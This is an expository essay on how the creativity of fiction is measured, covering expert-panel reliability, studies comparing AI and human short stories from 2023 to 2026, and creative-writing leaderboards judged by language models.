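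In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) made the same comparison with short stories. Students had ten minutes to write a story under one of two titles, "2305" or "Execution". Ten writers rated the 203 usable stories and reached an alpha of 0.92. A second group of raters, made up of 106 students, matched that figure only because the group was so large. Ten of them would have reached about 0.53. This time the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71, or about 0.77 after the correction for noise.

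Kaufman and colleagues suggest that students judge stories better than poems because more of them read fiction. *Rater-Domain Interactions in the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009) also reports that the expertise judges need varies with the kind of work. But the two expert panels also had different backgrounds. All ten story judges had experience reading student writing, whereas the poets were recruited through a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop and qualified by their publications. The poem study raises the possibility that creative writing teachers would judge beginners' poems better than prize-winning poets would. Some of the gap between 0.22 and 0.71 may therefore come from the choice of experts.

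A correlation of 0.71 is encouraging for anyone hoping to score fiction cheaply, but it falls short of the roughly 0.90 that Kaufman and colleagues cite as the usual minimum for replacing one set of scores with another when judging individual works. At 0.71, ordinary readers would disagree with writers about the order of one pair of stories in four.

### Who counts as an expert

If creativity is whatever appropriate observers agree on, the result depends on who the observers are. In an early study, Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls aged seven to 11. The artists' ratings correlated with the art teachers' at 0.65 and with the psychologists' at 0.44. Raters within each group agreed fairly well, so a researcher who had used only one group would have seen a respectable reliability figure and no sign that another group would have ranked the collages differently.

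Amabile later softened her position. Hennessey and colleagues (2011) say that judges need familiarity with a field more than standing in it, and that both children and adults have rated collages reliably. They add that physics or computer programming would need a much narrower group of judges. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed studies on this question in *Beyond New and Appropriate*. They conclude that novices are probably poor judges but that "quasi-experts", who have some experience but no recognised standing, may be a workable compromise.

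The evidence that Cseh and Jeffries collected is more mixed. In one study, gifted young writers judged poems and stories much as professional writers did. In another, three novices rating fashion illustrations agreed with one another as much as three experts did. Film critics gave lower scores than students, but the two groups' ratings correlated very highly, and the students who had seen the most films gave ratings closest to the critics'. Quasi-experts could replace experts in judging a writing task but not an engineering design. Across the studies in the review, an "expert" could be someone with three years of university coursework or eight years in a profession, and panels ranged from two judges to 134.

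Training might narrow the gap. In a small study of 20 drawings, five people with backgrounds in psychology did a brief training exercise, and their ratings then correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. But training judges breaks Amabile's rule against it. It also saves less effort than it seems to, because the training requires works that experts have already rated.

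More data won't settle whether a panel of experts can be wrong about creativity. Kaufman and colleagues ground the validity of the method in the claim that experts are "the final arbiters" of what is creative in their field. On that view, only a later panel could overrule a unanimous one. Yet the poem study also lists ways expert judges can fail: they may use inappropriate standards, misunderstand their instructions or have an agenda. None of these would necessarily lower alpha. Its more useful suggestion is to choose judges according to purpose. A film studio that wants to predict ticket sales should ask filmgoers, even if the directors' guild would give its prize to a different film. A score for AI-written novels would likewise need a label identifying the kind of judges used, since novelists and people who buy thrillers may disagree as much as the poets and the students did.

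### How scientists compare

A poet rating a haiku agrees with a colleague about as well as a scientist refereeing a paper does. The reliability of one poet's ratings was 0.33. The closest equivalent for journal referees is the mean intraclass correlation for a single referee, which was 0.34 in a review of 48 studies by Bornmann and colleagues. The panel of poets reached 0.83 because Kaufman's team averaged ten opinions, while a journal with two referees works with a reliability of about 0.5. Bornmann and colleagues also reported a mean kappa of 0.17 between referees, which they called low, but it isn't comparable with the poets' 0.83 because kappa measures agreement between individual verdicts, not the reliability of an average.

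The poets had an advantage over referees because all of them read all the poems, so a harsh poet was harsh to everyone. Two scientific manuscripts usually go to different referees, and allowing for this might make referees look slightly better. But Bornmann and colleagues also found that studies of more manuscripts reported lower agreement, apparently because journals publish small studies mainly when they find high agreement. In an analysis that gave the large studies more weight, the estimate of referee agreement was lower, at 0.23. Nobody in the creativity literature discussed here has checked published alphas for the same problem, though many of them also come from small studies.

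In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) gathered 134,991 reviews of research grant applications from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers often call good, the funders would need eight to 14 reviewers for each application, compared with about six poets for the SciFaiku. Low agreement between individual experts is therefore common when they assess complicated work of many kinds, not only literature.

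### Scores that don't last

The most serious limitation for measuring progress is that the ratings are relative. If judges spread the works evenly over six levels, as the poets were told to do, the average comes out near 3.5 however good the works are. Suppose one panel rates 100 AI stories from 2024 and another rates 100 from 2026. The two averages would be about the same even if every 2026 story was better than every 2024 story.

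Mixing AI stories with human ones helps because the AI stories' ratings can then rise or fall relative to the human ones, but the result still depends on which human stories are included. The same AI stories might rank first against work by students who had ten minutes to write and last against winners of a short-story prize. To follow a model over several years, a researcher would have to keep the human stories at the same standard, and judging that standard raises the original measurement problem again.

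Anchor works are a partial remedy. Kaufman and colleagues compare them to the questions that test developers reuse in different versions of a test, but say that they allow only limited comparison and that the technique can't be fully standardised. One difficulty is that a field's standards change. A turn of phrase that judges found fresh in 2022 may look like a chatbot's habit in 2026, and judges may then rate the same anchor work lower.

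Reliability also depends on how much the works in the sample vary in quality. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the least disagreement among its reviewers but the lowest reliability of the four. Its reviewers' scores were on average about half a point from the application's mean score on a seven-point scale. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that its applications all scored within a narrow range, so even small disagreements could change their order. Similarly, a panel judging fiction would look more reliable if it read a mixture of very good and very bad novels than if it read only a shortlist. If AI-written novels improved until most were competent, the panel's reliability could fall even if the judges were as careful as before.

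### Error or taste

Averaging reduces error when there is a true value to estimate. If ten people estimate the length of a table, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the average is closer to the truth than most of the guesses. There is no such true value when ten people rate how much they like olives.

A story that five judges rate at 6 and five rate at 1 has an average of 3.5, the same as a story that five rate at 3 and five rate at 4. A publisher might well prefer the first story because it has five passionate admirers. A developer who trained a model on the averages would treat the two stories as equally good and have no reason to aim for the first kind. *The Goldfinch* won a Pulitzer Prize and also received scathing reviews, and a mean rating would hide much of what is interesting about that reception.

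Two-thirds of the variation in one poet's ratings was unique to that poet, but the Spearman–Brown formula can't show whether it came from carelessness or from a consistent preference, such as a liking for jokes about robots. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow three terms from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a judge's general harshness or leniency. Pattern noise is a particular judge's reaction to a particular kind of case, such as a reviewer's consistent harshness toward statistical proposals. Occasion noise is the difference between the ratings a judge would give the same case on Monday and on Friday. Literary taste would count as pattern noise, even though it isn't random error.

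Among the grant reviewers, general harshness explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. More than half was an unexplained mixture of pattern noise, occasion noise and anything else the analysis couldn't attribute. To separate taste from error, researchers need judges to rate the same works again after they have had time to forget their first scores. The more closely a poet's second ratings match the first, the more they reflect stable taste rather than guessing. Judges in both of the Kaufman studies gave each work only one final rating, so the proportions of taste and error are unknown.

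There is some evidence that judges disagree partly because their tastes differ. The specialists who scored product ideas for Hirota and colleagues each applied a fairly consistent standard of their own, which would not happen if their disagreements were random. Their agreement also varied by criterion. Krippendorff's alpha for innovativeness, the criterion closest to creativity, was 0.33 in one field and 0.46 in another, but for advantage over competitors it was slightly below zero in both. The 2008 comparison of students and poets is further evidence, because adding more students made the student average steadier without bringing it closer to the poets' average.

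Some scholars of peer review think disagreement can be a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement shows that a journal has chosen reviewers who are too alike. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an applicant's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, perhaps because they saw more to argue about. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is healthy, but only up to a limit. If swapping the reviewers would reverse the decision, the outcome depends more on who read the proposal than on what it said, and it matters little to the applicant whether the reviewers were careless or honestly disagreed.

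### What a pooled score can predict

Defenders of the technique can reasonably answer the worry about taste by saying that a panel's average can be useful even if it isn't the true quality of anything, because it predicts what other people will think. By the same arithmetic, one poet's rating should correlate at 0.33 with a new poet's rating. The average of ten poets should correlate at 0.52 with that new poet's rating, and at 0.83 with the average of ten new poets. So whatever the private part of each rating consists of, the panel's average also reflects something its members share with poets outside the panel.

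It also helps that people can agree on a judgment they can't explain. Spangher and colleagues found that people agree moderately or well on most of the concepts, such as comic voice, that language models struggle to convey to one another in words. Amabile's refusal to give judges a rubric therefore looks sensible, since a rubric would leave such qualities out.

The prediction holds only for new judges from the same population. Ratings from ten poets can predict those of other published poets, but they predicted little about the preferences of students in California, and the ratings of Amabile's psychologists were poor predictors of her artists' ratings. The prediction may also stop holding over time, because later experts may revise the verdict. A claim that AI fiction has reached some level is therefore testable only if it names the panel, the comparison works and the year.

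### From haiku to novels

Researchers developed and tested the technique on works that a judge can take in quickly, such as collages, poems and ten-minute stories. The expert panels that have judged AI fiction since 2023 have also read mainly short pieces. Amabile's original version compared only works made in response to the same prompt. Later research found that judges can also rate works from very different assignments, which removes one obstacle to using the technique on novels, since they would not share a prompt.

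Her tasks were also ones that most people could do without special skill, because she was studying the effects of surroundings and wanted differences in talent to matter as little as possible. Writing a novel does take special skill, which would spoil an experiment on motivation but is not a problem when comparing a model's skill with a novelist's.

Reading time strictly limits how many novels a panel can judge. At eight hours a book, reading 205 novels would take each judge 1,640 hours, or about 41 working weeks. Even 20 novels would take four weeks, and a judge comparing them would have to remember the first while reading the twentieth. Cseh and Jeffries found no research on how many works a judge can compare at once, although Amabile's early results gave some sign that long rating sessions tire judges and make their comparisons worse.

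It is also not known how closely readers of novels would agree. If they agreed as well as the writers who rated the short stories, the average of eight readers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.90, and reading 20 novels would take them a total of 1,280 hours. If they agreed only as well as the poets, the same reliability would take 19 readers and 3,040 hours.

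## Expert writers test AI short fiction, 2023 to 2026

In two experiments led by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, trained writers judged AI and human prose without being told its source. In 2023 the judges strongly preferred stories from the *New Yorker* to stories by language models. In 2025 a different group narrowly preferred a model's writing to that of their fellow writers. The experiments used different tasks, text lengths and human competitors, so the two results don't by themselves show rapid progress.

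### Fourteen questions about a story

The earlier experiment, reported in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It scores a finished story on the same four qualities that an older psychological test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, measures in people: fluency (how many ideas they have), flexibility (how varied the ideas are), originality and elaboration.

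Eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, proposed ways to measure each quality. They worked for 20 minutes without an example, then revised their proposals after reading a short piece from the *New Yorker*. Many of their 126 proposals overlapped, so the researchers sorted them into 14 groups and turned one proposal from each group into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". A story's score is its number of yes answers.

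The researchers cite Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique as a basis for the test, although she gave her judges no rubric. The checklist has an advantage over her relative ratings for tracking progress, because the pass mark for a yes-or-no question could in principle stay fixed from year to year.

Twelve of the 48 stories were *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each plot to one sentence, from which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each wrote a story. Their drafts were often too short, so the researchers had the models expand them repeatedly, up to 20 times, until they were within 200 words of the original's length.

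Ten new experts then read the stories in groups of four that shared a plot. Three experts judged each group, and each spent at least two hours on it. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time.

The table gives pass rates for five of the 14 tests. The last column, calculated from those rates, is the kappa that judges would reach if they ignored each story and said yes at random, at the average rate for that story's source.

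| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Kappa | Kappa from source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 22% | 33% | 56% | 92% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Character development | 8% | 17% | 17% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Ending | 8% | 19% | 33% | 92% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Subtext | 3% | 11% | 6% | 89% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Original theme | 0% | 19% | 11% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Experts agreed least about coherence, although it sounds like the most factual of these questions. This is partly because the models did fairly well on it, which narrowed the gap between human and AI stories. That gap accounts for most of the agreement on several tests. Experts reached a kappa of 0.66 on subtext, for example, but almost entirely because they passed the *New Yorker* stories and failed the rest. Theme was the only test on which they agreed much more than the stories' sources alone would produce.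 The tests were therefore good at separating *New Yorker* stories from those of 2023 chatbots, but their kappas are weak evidence that they could rank two good AI stories.

The experts were more consistent about how many tests a story passed. One expert's count correlated with another's at 0.69, though the same gap between sources raises this correlation too.

The comparison put the models at some disadvantage, because they had to stretch a one-sentence summary, while the magazine's authors had invented their own plots and had no reason to pad them. The researchers considered including stories by amateurs but found them too difficult and expensive to collect, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 wrote better or worse than an ordinary person. The pass marks may also be partly relative, since the experts could change their answers after reading the other stories in the group.

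### A page in another writer's style

Two years later, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers for a different task: imitating well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. They were paid $75 per passage and had no time limit. Each assignment came with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen, taken from a real passage by that author.

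OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This method, called prompting, includes the samples in the model's input without training it further. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They excluded the passages on which the test assignments were based from this training.

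The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers, recruited online, judged the passages in pairs, one human and one AI. The writers never saw their own work. Each reader chose the better-written passage in some pairs. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

The paper reports odds ratios, which can make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, its odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is 2.8 divided by 0.35, or about 8. The table converts the results into the percentage of choices that went to the AI passage.

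| Condition and question | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

With prompting alone, the experts preferred the human writers by nearly three to one. Fine-tuning reversed that preference, though much more clearly for style than for quality. Fine-tuning produced only 30 AI passages, each of which the researchers compared with three human ones. Three experts judged each of the 90 pairs for quality, and they agreed so closely (kappa of 0.67) that their judgments add less information than independent ones would. The study's main analysis accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for several readers judging the same pair. A rough adjustment for this puts the 95% interval for the 58%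 quality result at about 49% to 67%, so the experts might have had no overall preference on quality. The results for style and for general readers are too large for the same adjustment to matter.

The agreement also changes how to interpret the 58%. Two experts picked the same passage in about 84% of pairs, so they mostly saw a clear winner, sometimes human and sometimes AI, rather than choosing at random between equally good passages.

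### Experts and general readers

General readers favoured the AI passages even before fine-tuning, at least on quality. Beyond that tendency, they agreed little with one another (kappa for quality was only 0.08 with prompting and 0.12 with fine-tuning).

General readers also gave different reasons for their choices than the experts did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, compared the two groups' explanations. General readers often wrote that a passage was "easier to follow" or had moved them, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and access to a character's inner life. Students and poets differed in a similar way in Kaufman's haiku study, where the larger group also applied its own standard.

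The AI detector Pangram, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The higher a passage's score on the detector, the less the experts liked it, while general readers were much less sensitive to the score.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers better represent the people who buy books. That seems fair, but comparing two pages for about $15 an hour is different from choosing a book to spend a week reading.

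### Follow-ups in 2026

The companion paper seems to use the same passages and the same 28 experts, with 131 general readers instead of 516, so it is not an independent replication. It reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures look stronger than the ones above because each pair was decided by a majority vote of three experts, which widens a lead.

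The paper adds interviews with 21 of the writers, held after they learned whether the passages they had chosen were written by AI or by people. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. Others changed their view of what writing is for, giving more weight to the process and the writer's intention. Such a change would make sense, but it also means they changed their standard after learning the result.

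Larger groups of ordinary readers have given answers similar to those in the 2025 experiment. In a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz in support of their findings, though the majority was slight and the readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI.

A study from Villanova University used whole stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) attributes it to Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg and reports that people liked the AI texts more, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that 1,682 readers took part and that the study used three human stories and three AI versions of them. That is enough readers to establish how people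 feel about those six stories, but three pairs are too few to represent fiction in general, because another three human stories might have done better or worse.

Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* that readers often rated the AI versions higher only until they learned who had written them. The 2025 experiment was blind throughout, so it can't show whether readers' preferences would change once they knew who wrote each story. Blind reading is the right choice for measuring the text itself, but it may not be for predicting sales, since buyers usually see a name on the cover.

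There is less evidence about scripts. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) tested a system that learns writing skills from novels and applies them to scripts for short dramas. In a blind comparison, one professional screenwriter preferred the system's version to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing at random would give a result at least that good about 30% of the time. Five readers also compared the system with and without its learned skills, but two of them had co-written the paper.

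### Why the verdict reversed

Both conditions of the 2025 experiment used GPT-4o, so better models can't explain the change in results between them. The main difference was that the researchers prompted GPT-4o in one condition and fine-tuned an August 2024 version of it in the other. The conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the prompted one also included two other models and 20 more authors.

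Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Two findings support that explanation. Before fine-tuning, a high density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detector score and the experts' dislike of it. Afterwards the share was close to zero, so fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that were spoiling otherwise competent prose. Models fine-tuned on prolific authors also did no better than the others, although they had more text to train on. Training and running a model cost from $25 to $276 per author, depending mainly on how much the author had written.

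However, fine-tuning is also training, and each model learned from an author's complete works, so it may have gained something that prompting could never have brought out. Either way, a test that only prompts a model can badly underestimate what somebody could get from it by fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81. This makes trends over time hard to interpret, since fiction scores could improve because of new models or because testers learned to use the old ones better.

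The task favoured the fine-tuned model, which had been trained on thousands of examples in almost the same format, each turning a description into a page in the author's style. The human writers had 20 excerpts to study and were imitating someone else for a fee, whereas the *New Yorker* writers in the 2023 test were writing as themselves and an editor had already selected their work. Beating an MFA student's imitation of Rushdie does not show that the model can beat Rushdie. The researchers did not include the original passages in the comparison because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

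Researchers disagree about how much imitation has to do with writing. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about a writing app, calls the fine-tuning experiment thought-provoking but notes that writers see imitating a style as a contrived task because they mainly want to find their own voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply in effect that many writers learn by imitation. They cite George Saunders, who teaches creative writing at Syracuse University, on students arriving as imitators of other writers. They also argue that the task takes composition as well as mimicry, since a writer still has to choose every word. Both points are reasonable, but the task is easier than writing a story because the assignment supplied the events, the point of view and the emotional direction, which are much of what a storyteller has to invent.

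The reversal is therefore mainly evidence about elicitation on an easier task. It can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement between 2023 and 2025, because the two experiments had no story, judge panel or human competitor in common.

### How AI stories differ in their plots

Fine-tuning for style also leaves open whether models plan stories differently from people. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies. A model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote stories from the same prompts. The full set contained 61,608 stories averaging 4,753 words, about ten times the length of the passages in the fine-tuning experiment.

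There were too many stories to read by hand, so the researchers used models for the analysis. GPT-5.1 summarized 600 stories under headings such as plot, character and time, compared the summaries of stories written from the same prompt, and proposed questions whose answers might distinguish the authors. After merging duplicates, the team had 304 questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story, and its answers agreed well with human answers on a sample of 240 (kappa 0.84).

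A simple classifier then tried to separate human from AI stories using only the 257 questions that had nothing to do with style. It scored 93.2% on a measure of accuracy that gives the two groups equal weight. Some of the largest differences were these:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
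| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |

Better phrasing barely hides these differences. When the researchers had a model rewrite clichés and purple prose in 278 of Gemini's stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. They expect narrative habits to last longer than habits of phrasing, because changing a plot means rewriting the story. Their test covered edited stories, though, and a model fine-tuned on a novelist's books might also pick up some of that novelist's plotting habits.

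None of these features measures quality. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programs in the 1940s and 1950s, and the models follow it more strictly than published authors do. The models name an emotion outright in 8% of stories, compared with 29% for people. Many readers also like a tidy plot with a hero who solves the problem. The comparison is also biased, because GPT-5.1 was used to find differences and the models wrote from prompts that were based on the human stories. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cautions that StoryScope's questions on perspective don't fully capture what literary theorists mean by voice and point of view.

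The finding about variety is more relevant to quality. The five models' stories were similar to one another on these features, while the human stories varied more. The human story behind each prompt was more unusual than all five AI stories written from it 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Some of this difference is expected because thousands of people wrote the human stories, while only five models wrote the AI ones. But it matches earlier work described in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), in which models asked for several stories repeated plot elements that human writers rarely duplicated. That review calls AI literature "both shallow and narrow". Judges comparing one AI passage with one human passage can notice shallowness, but they can't detect narrowness from a single pair.

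### From one page to 300

Readers judge a novel as a whole, so an AI could win most comparisons of short passages and still write a novel that annoys them. A 300-page novel has about 90,000 words, or 200 passages of 450 words. If the AI won each passage's comparison 58% of the time, it would almost certainly win most of the 200. But while showing a character's fear as a tightening chest may seem vivid on one page, the reader is likely to be annoyed by the thirtieth time, even though each of those pages might have won its own comparison.

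Chakrabarty and colleagues chose to test short passages partly because they thought the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without help. They defend the passage as a building block because it isolates the voice a writer must sustain through a longer work, and they point out that people also write novels piece by piece. They expect models to manage long narratives eventually. Their argument justifies studying single pages, since a writer who can't produce one good page won't produce 300. Failing the test would therefore be informative, although passing it would leave most of what a novel requires untested.

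One sample assignment in the experiment asks for the final scene of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, in which the narrator watches footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower on September 11 and thinks the woman may be her friend Reva. The instructions explain that Reva is lost, that the narrator plays the tape again and again, and that she feels an unsettling admiration for the woman. A writer or a model can turn this into a striking page, and the judges saw only that page. In the novel, the scene depends on the preceding account of a narrator who takes pills to sleep through a year of her life and treats her friend badly. Moshfegh had to invent that year, decide how much of Reva to show and keep the reader interested until the end.

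## Leaderboards scored by language models

Expert panels are slow, and AI companies release new models almost every week. Creative writing leaderboards keep up by using language models as judges instead of human readers. One of the most widely used leaderboards is EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, by the developer Samuel Paech.

### How EQ-Bench scores a story

In EQ-Bench, each model answers 32 prompts three times each, producing 96 pieces. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a noir romance set at Coney Island in 1937. Many of the prompts require things that models do badly, such as humour or keeping track of where characters are standing. Paech chose these prompts because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the previous version, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation.

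The judge is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It first grades each piece on its own against 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity, and the grades are combined into a score from 0 to 100. It then compares pieces by the model being tested with pieces by models of similar standing. Each time, it picks a winner on nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. A program converts the results into ratings, giving bigger wins more weight. It then runs more comparisons against the models now ranked near the tested model until the rating settles. Testing one model costs about $10.

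### What a rating gap means

The ratings are on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. As Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe the usual practice, two models' answers to the same request count as a game between two players. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

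If model A is rated 1600 and model B is rated 1400, A should win about 76% of its comparisons with B. The 200-point gap divided by 400 is 0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, and 1 / (1 + 0.32) is about 0.76.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write better fiction and compared it with the untrained original on a benchmark called FictionBench. The original was rated 1000 and the trained model 1181. Under the Elo formula, that gap corresponds to a 73.9% win rate for the trained model, which is the figure they report.

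With only two models, a rating restates the win rate. Ratings are more useful with dozens of models, because a program can find the ratings that make all the observed results most likely, then use them to predict comparisons that never took place. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, each gap is about 200 points, so A is rated about 400 points above C and should beat it 91% of the time.

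That prediction fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) list such circular preferences among the errors that can badly distort rankings made by model judges. They propose entering probabilities into the formula instead of wins and losses, so that a narrow preference might count as 0.55 of a win.

A 200-point gap on EQ-Bench need not mean a 76% win rate, as it would on the standard Elo scale. To keep ratings stable as new models arrive, the benchmark fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, at 200. Fixing two ratings also sets the size of a rating point. Weighting results by margin moves rating gaps further from simple win rates.

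### A scale with no novelist on it

Like any Bradley–Terry ratings, these would not change if every model's stories improved by the same amount. EQ-Bench's website calls the Elo score in a sister test of emotional intelligence "a relative ranking score".

The two fixed models help somewhat, because a new model that beats DeepSeek-R1 more often than its predecessor did has probably improved, at least by the judge's standards. But both are language models, so a rating of 1900 would put a model well above DeepSeek-R1 without showing whether it writes better or worse than a good novelist, or even a competent one. Finding that out would require entering the novelist's work in the same comparisons.

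### Lech Mazur's switch to comparisons

Lech Mazur runs another well-known leaderboard, in which each model writes stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the original version collected 500 stories per model, and seven language models scored each story on a 16-question rubric. A model's result was its average score out of ten.

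In April 2026 Mazur dropped these averages from the main ranking. The judges now compare pairs of stories that must include the same elements, and a program combines the margins into one rating per model.

The likely reason is that absolute scores bunch together near the top. Two versions of Motwani and colleagues' small model scored 80.3 and 80.9 out of 100 on a benchmark that uses absolute scores. On FictionBench, which uses comparisons, the same two versions beat the original model 57.5% and 73.9% of the time. The benchmarks have different prompts and judges, so the contrast isn't purely due to the scoring method, but a gap of 0.6 points would be easy to dismiss as noise. Comparisons also force a judge to choose between two stories that it might otherwise give the same score.

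The change made progress over time harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capabilities, stopped updating its copy of Mazur's results and kept the last absolute scores, from August 2025. It objects that the new ratings depend on which models are in the pool. Adding or removing a model triggers a recalculation, so another model's rating can change even though its stories haven't.

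The rating formula also affects where a model ranks. Mazur's main rating uses Thurstone's model of comparative judgment, and a Bradley–Terry rating is listed beside it for reference. In the first pairwise table, Baidu's Ernie 5 came 17th of 23 models on the main rating, but its Bradley–Terry rating was tied for last, far below the others. Ernie 5 probably lost every recorded comparison. A model that does so has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a lower number always fits the results better.

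Both leaderboards may also partly measure general ability. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated at 0.77 with their EQ-Bench ratings and at 0.47 with their scores on Mazur's benchmark. MMLU-Pro scores correlated even more strongly with ratings based on human votes in the creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, so the use of model judges can't fully explain the correlations. More capable models may write better stories, or people and model judges may both reward general polish.

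### How often model judges match readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post fiction in response to prompts. Each judge had to pick the story with more upvotes. To make upvotes a better guide to quality, the researchers used only pairs with a clear difference in votes, where the story with more upvotes had been online for less time. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the readers' preference 73% of the time, while small open models did so 56% to 60% of the time.

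The researchers also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs. The simplest kind gives each story a number *r*, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred story wins. Training therefore raises the preferred story's score relative to the other's whenever the two are too close or in the wrong order. The best reward models reached 78% accuracy. Having another type of reward model write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, although doing so usually helps in mathematics.

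Readers disagree, so a judge can't be expected to reach 100%. General readers in Chakrabarty's 2025 experiment barely agreed on which passage was better, so 73% is a respectable result for predicting popularity on Reddit. But that accuracy doesn't carry over well to stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write stories for 40 of the prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for each. Crowdworkers preferred the model's best pick to its worst only 56.4% of the time.

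Newer judges have not clearly done better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included 526 pairs of creative texts, typically a few thousand words or less, in which human preferences depended on qualities such as style and emotional effect. Judges matched those preferences about 51% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on this many pairs, and only 57% with a rubric. Because the pairs differ from LitBench's, the lower figures don't show that judges have got worse. They suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how the two texts differ.

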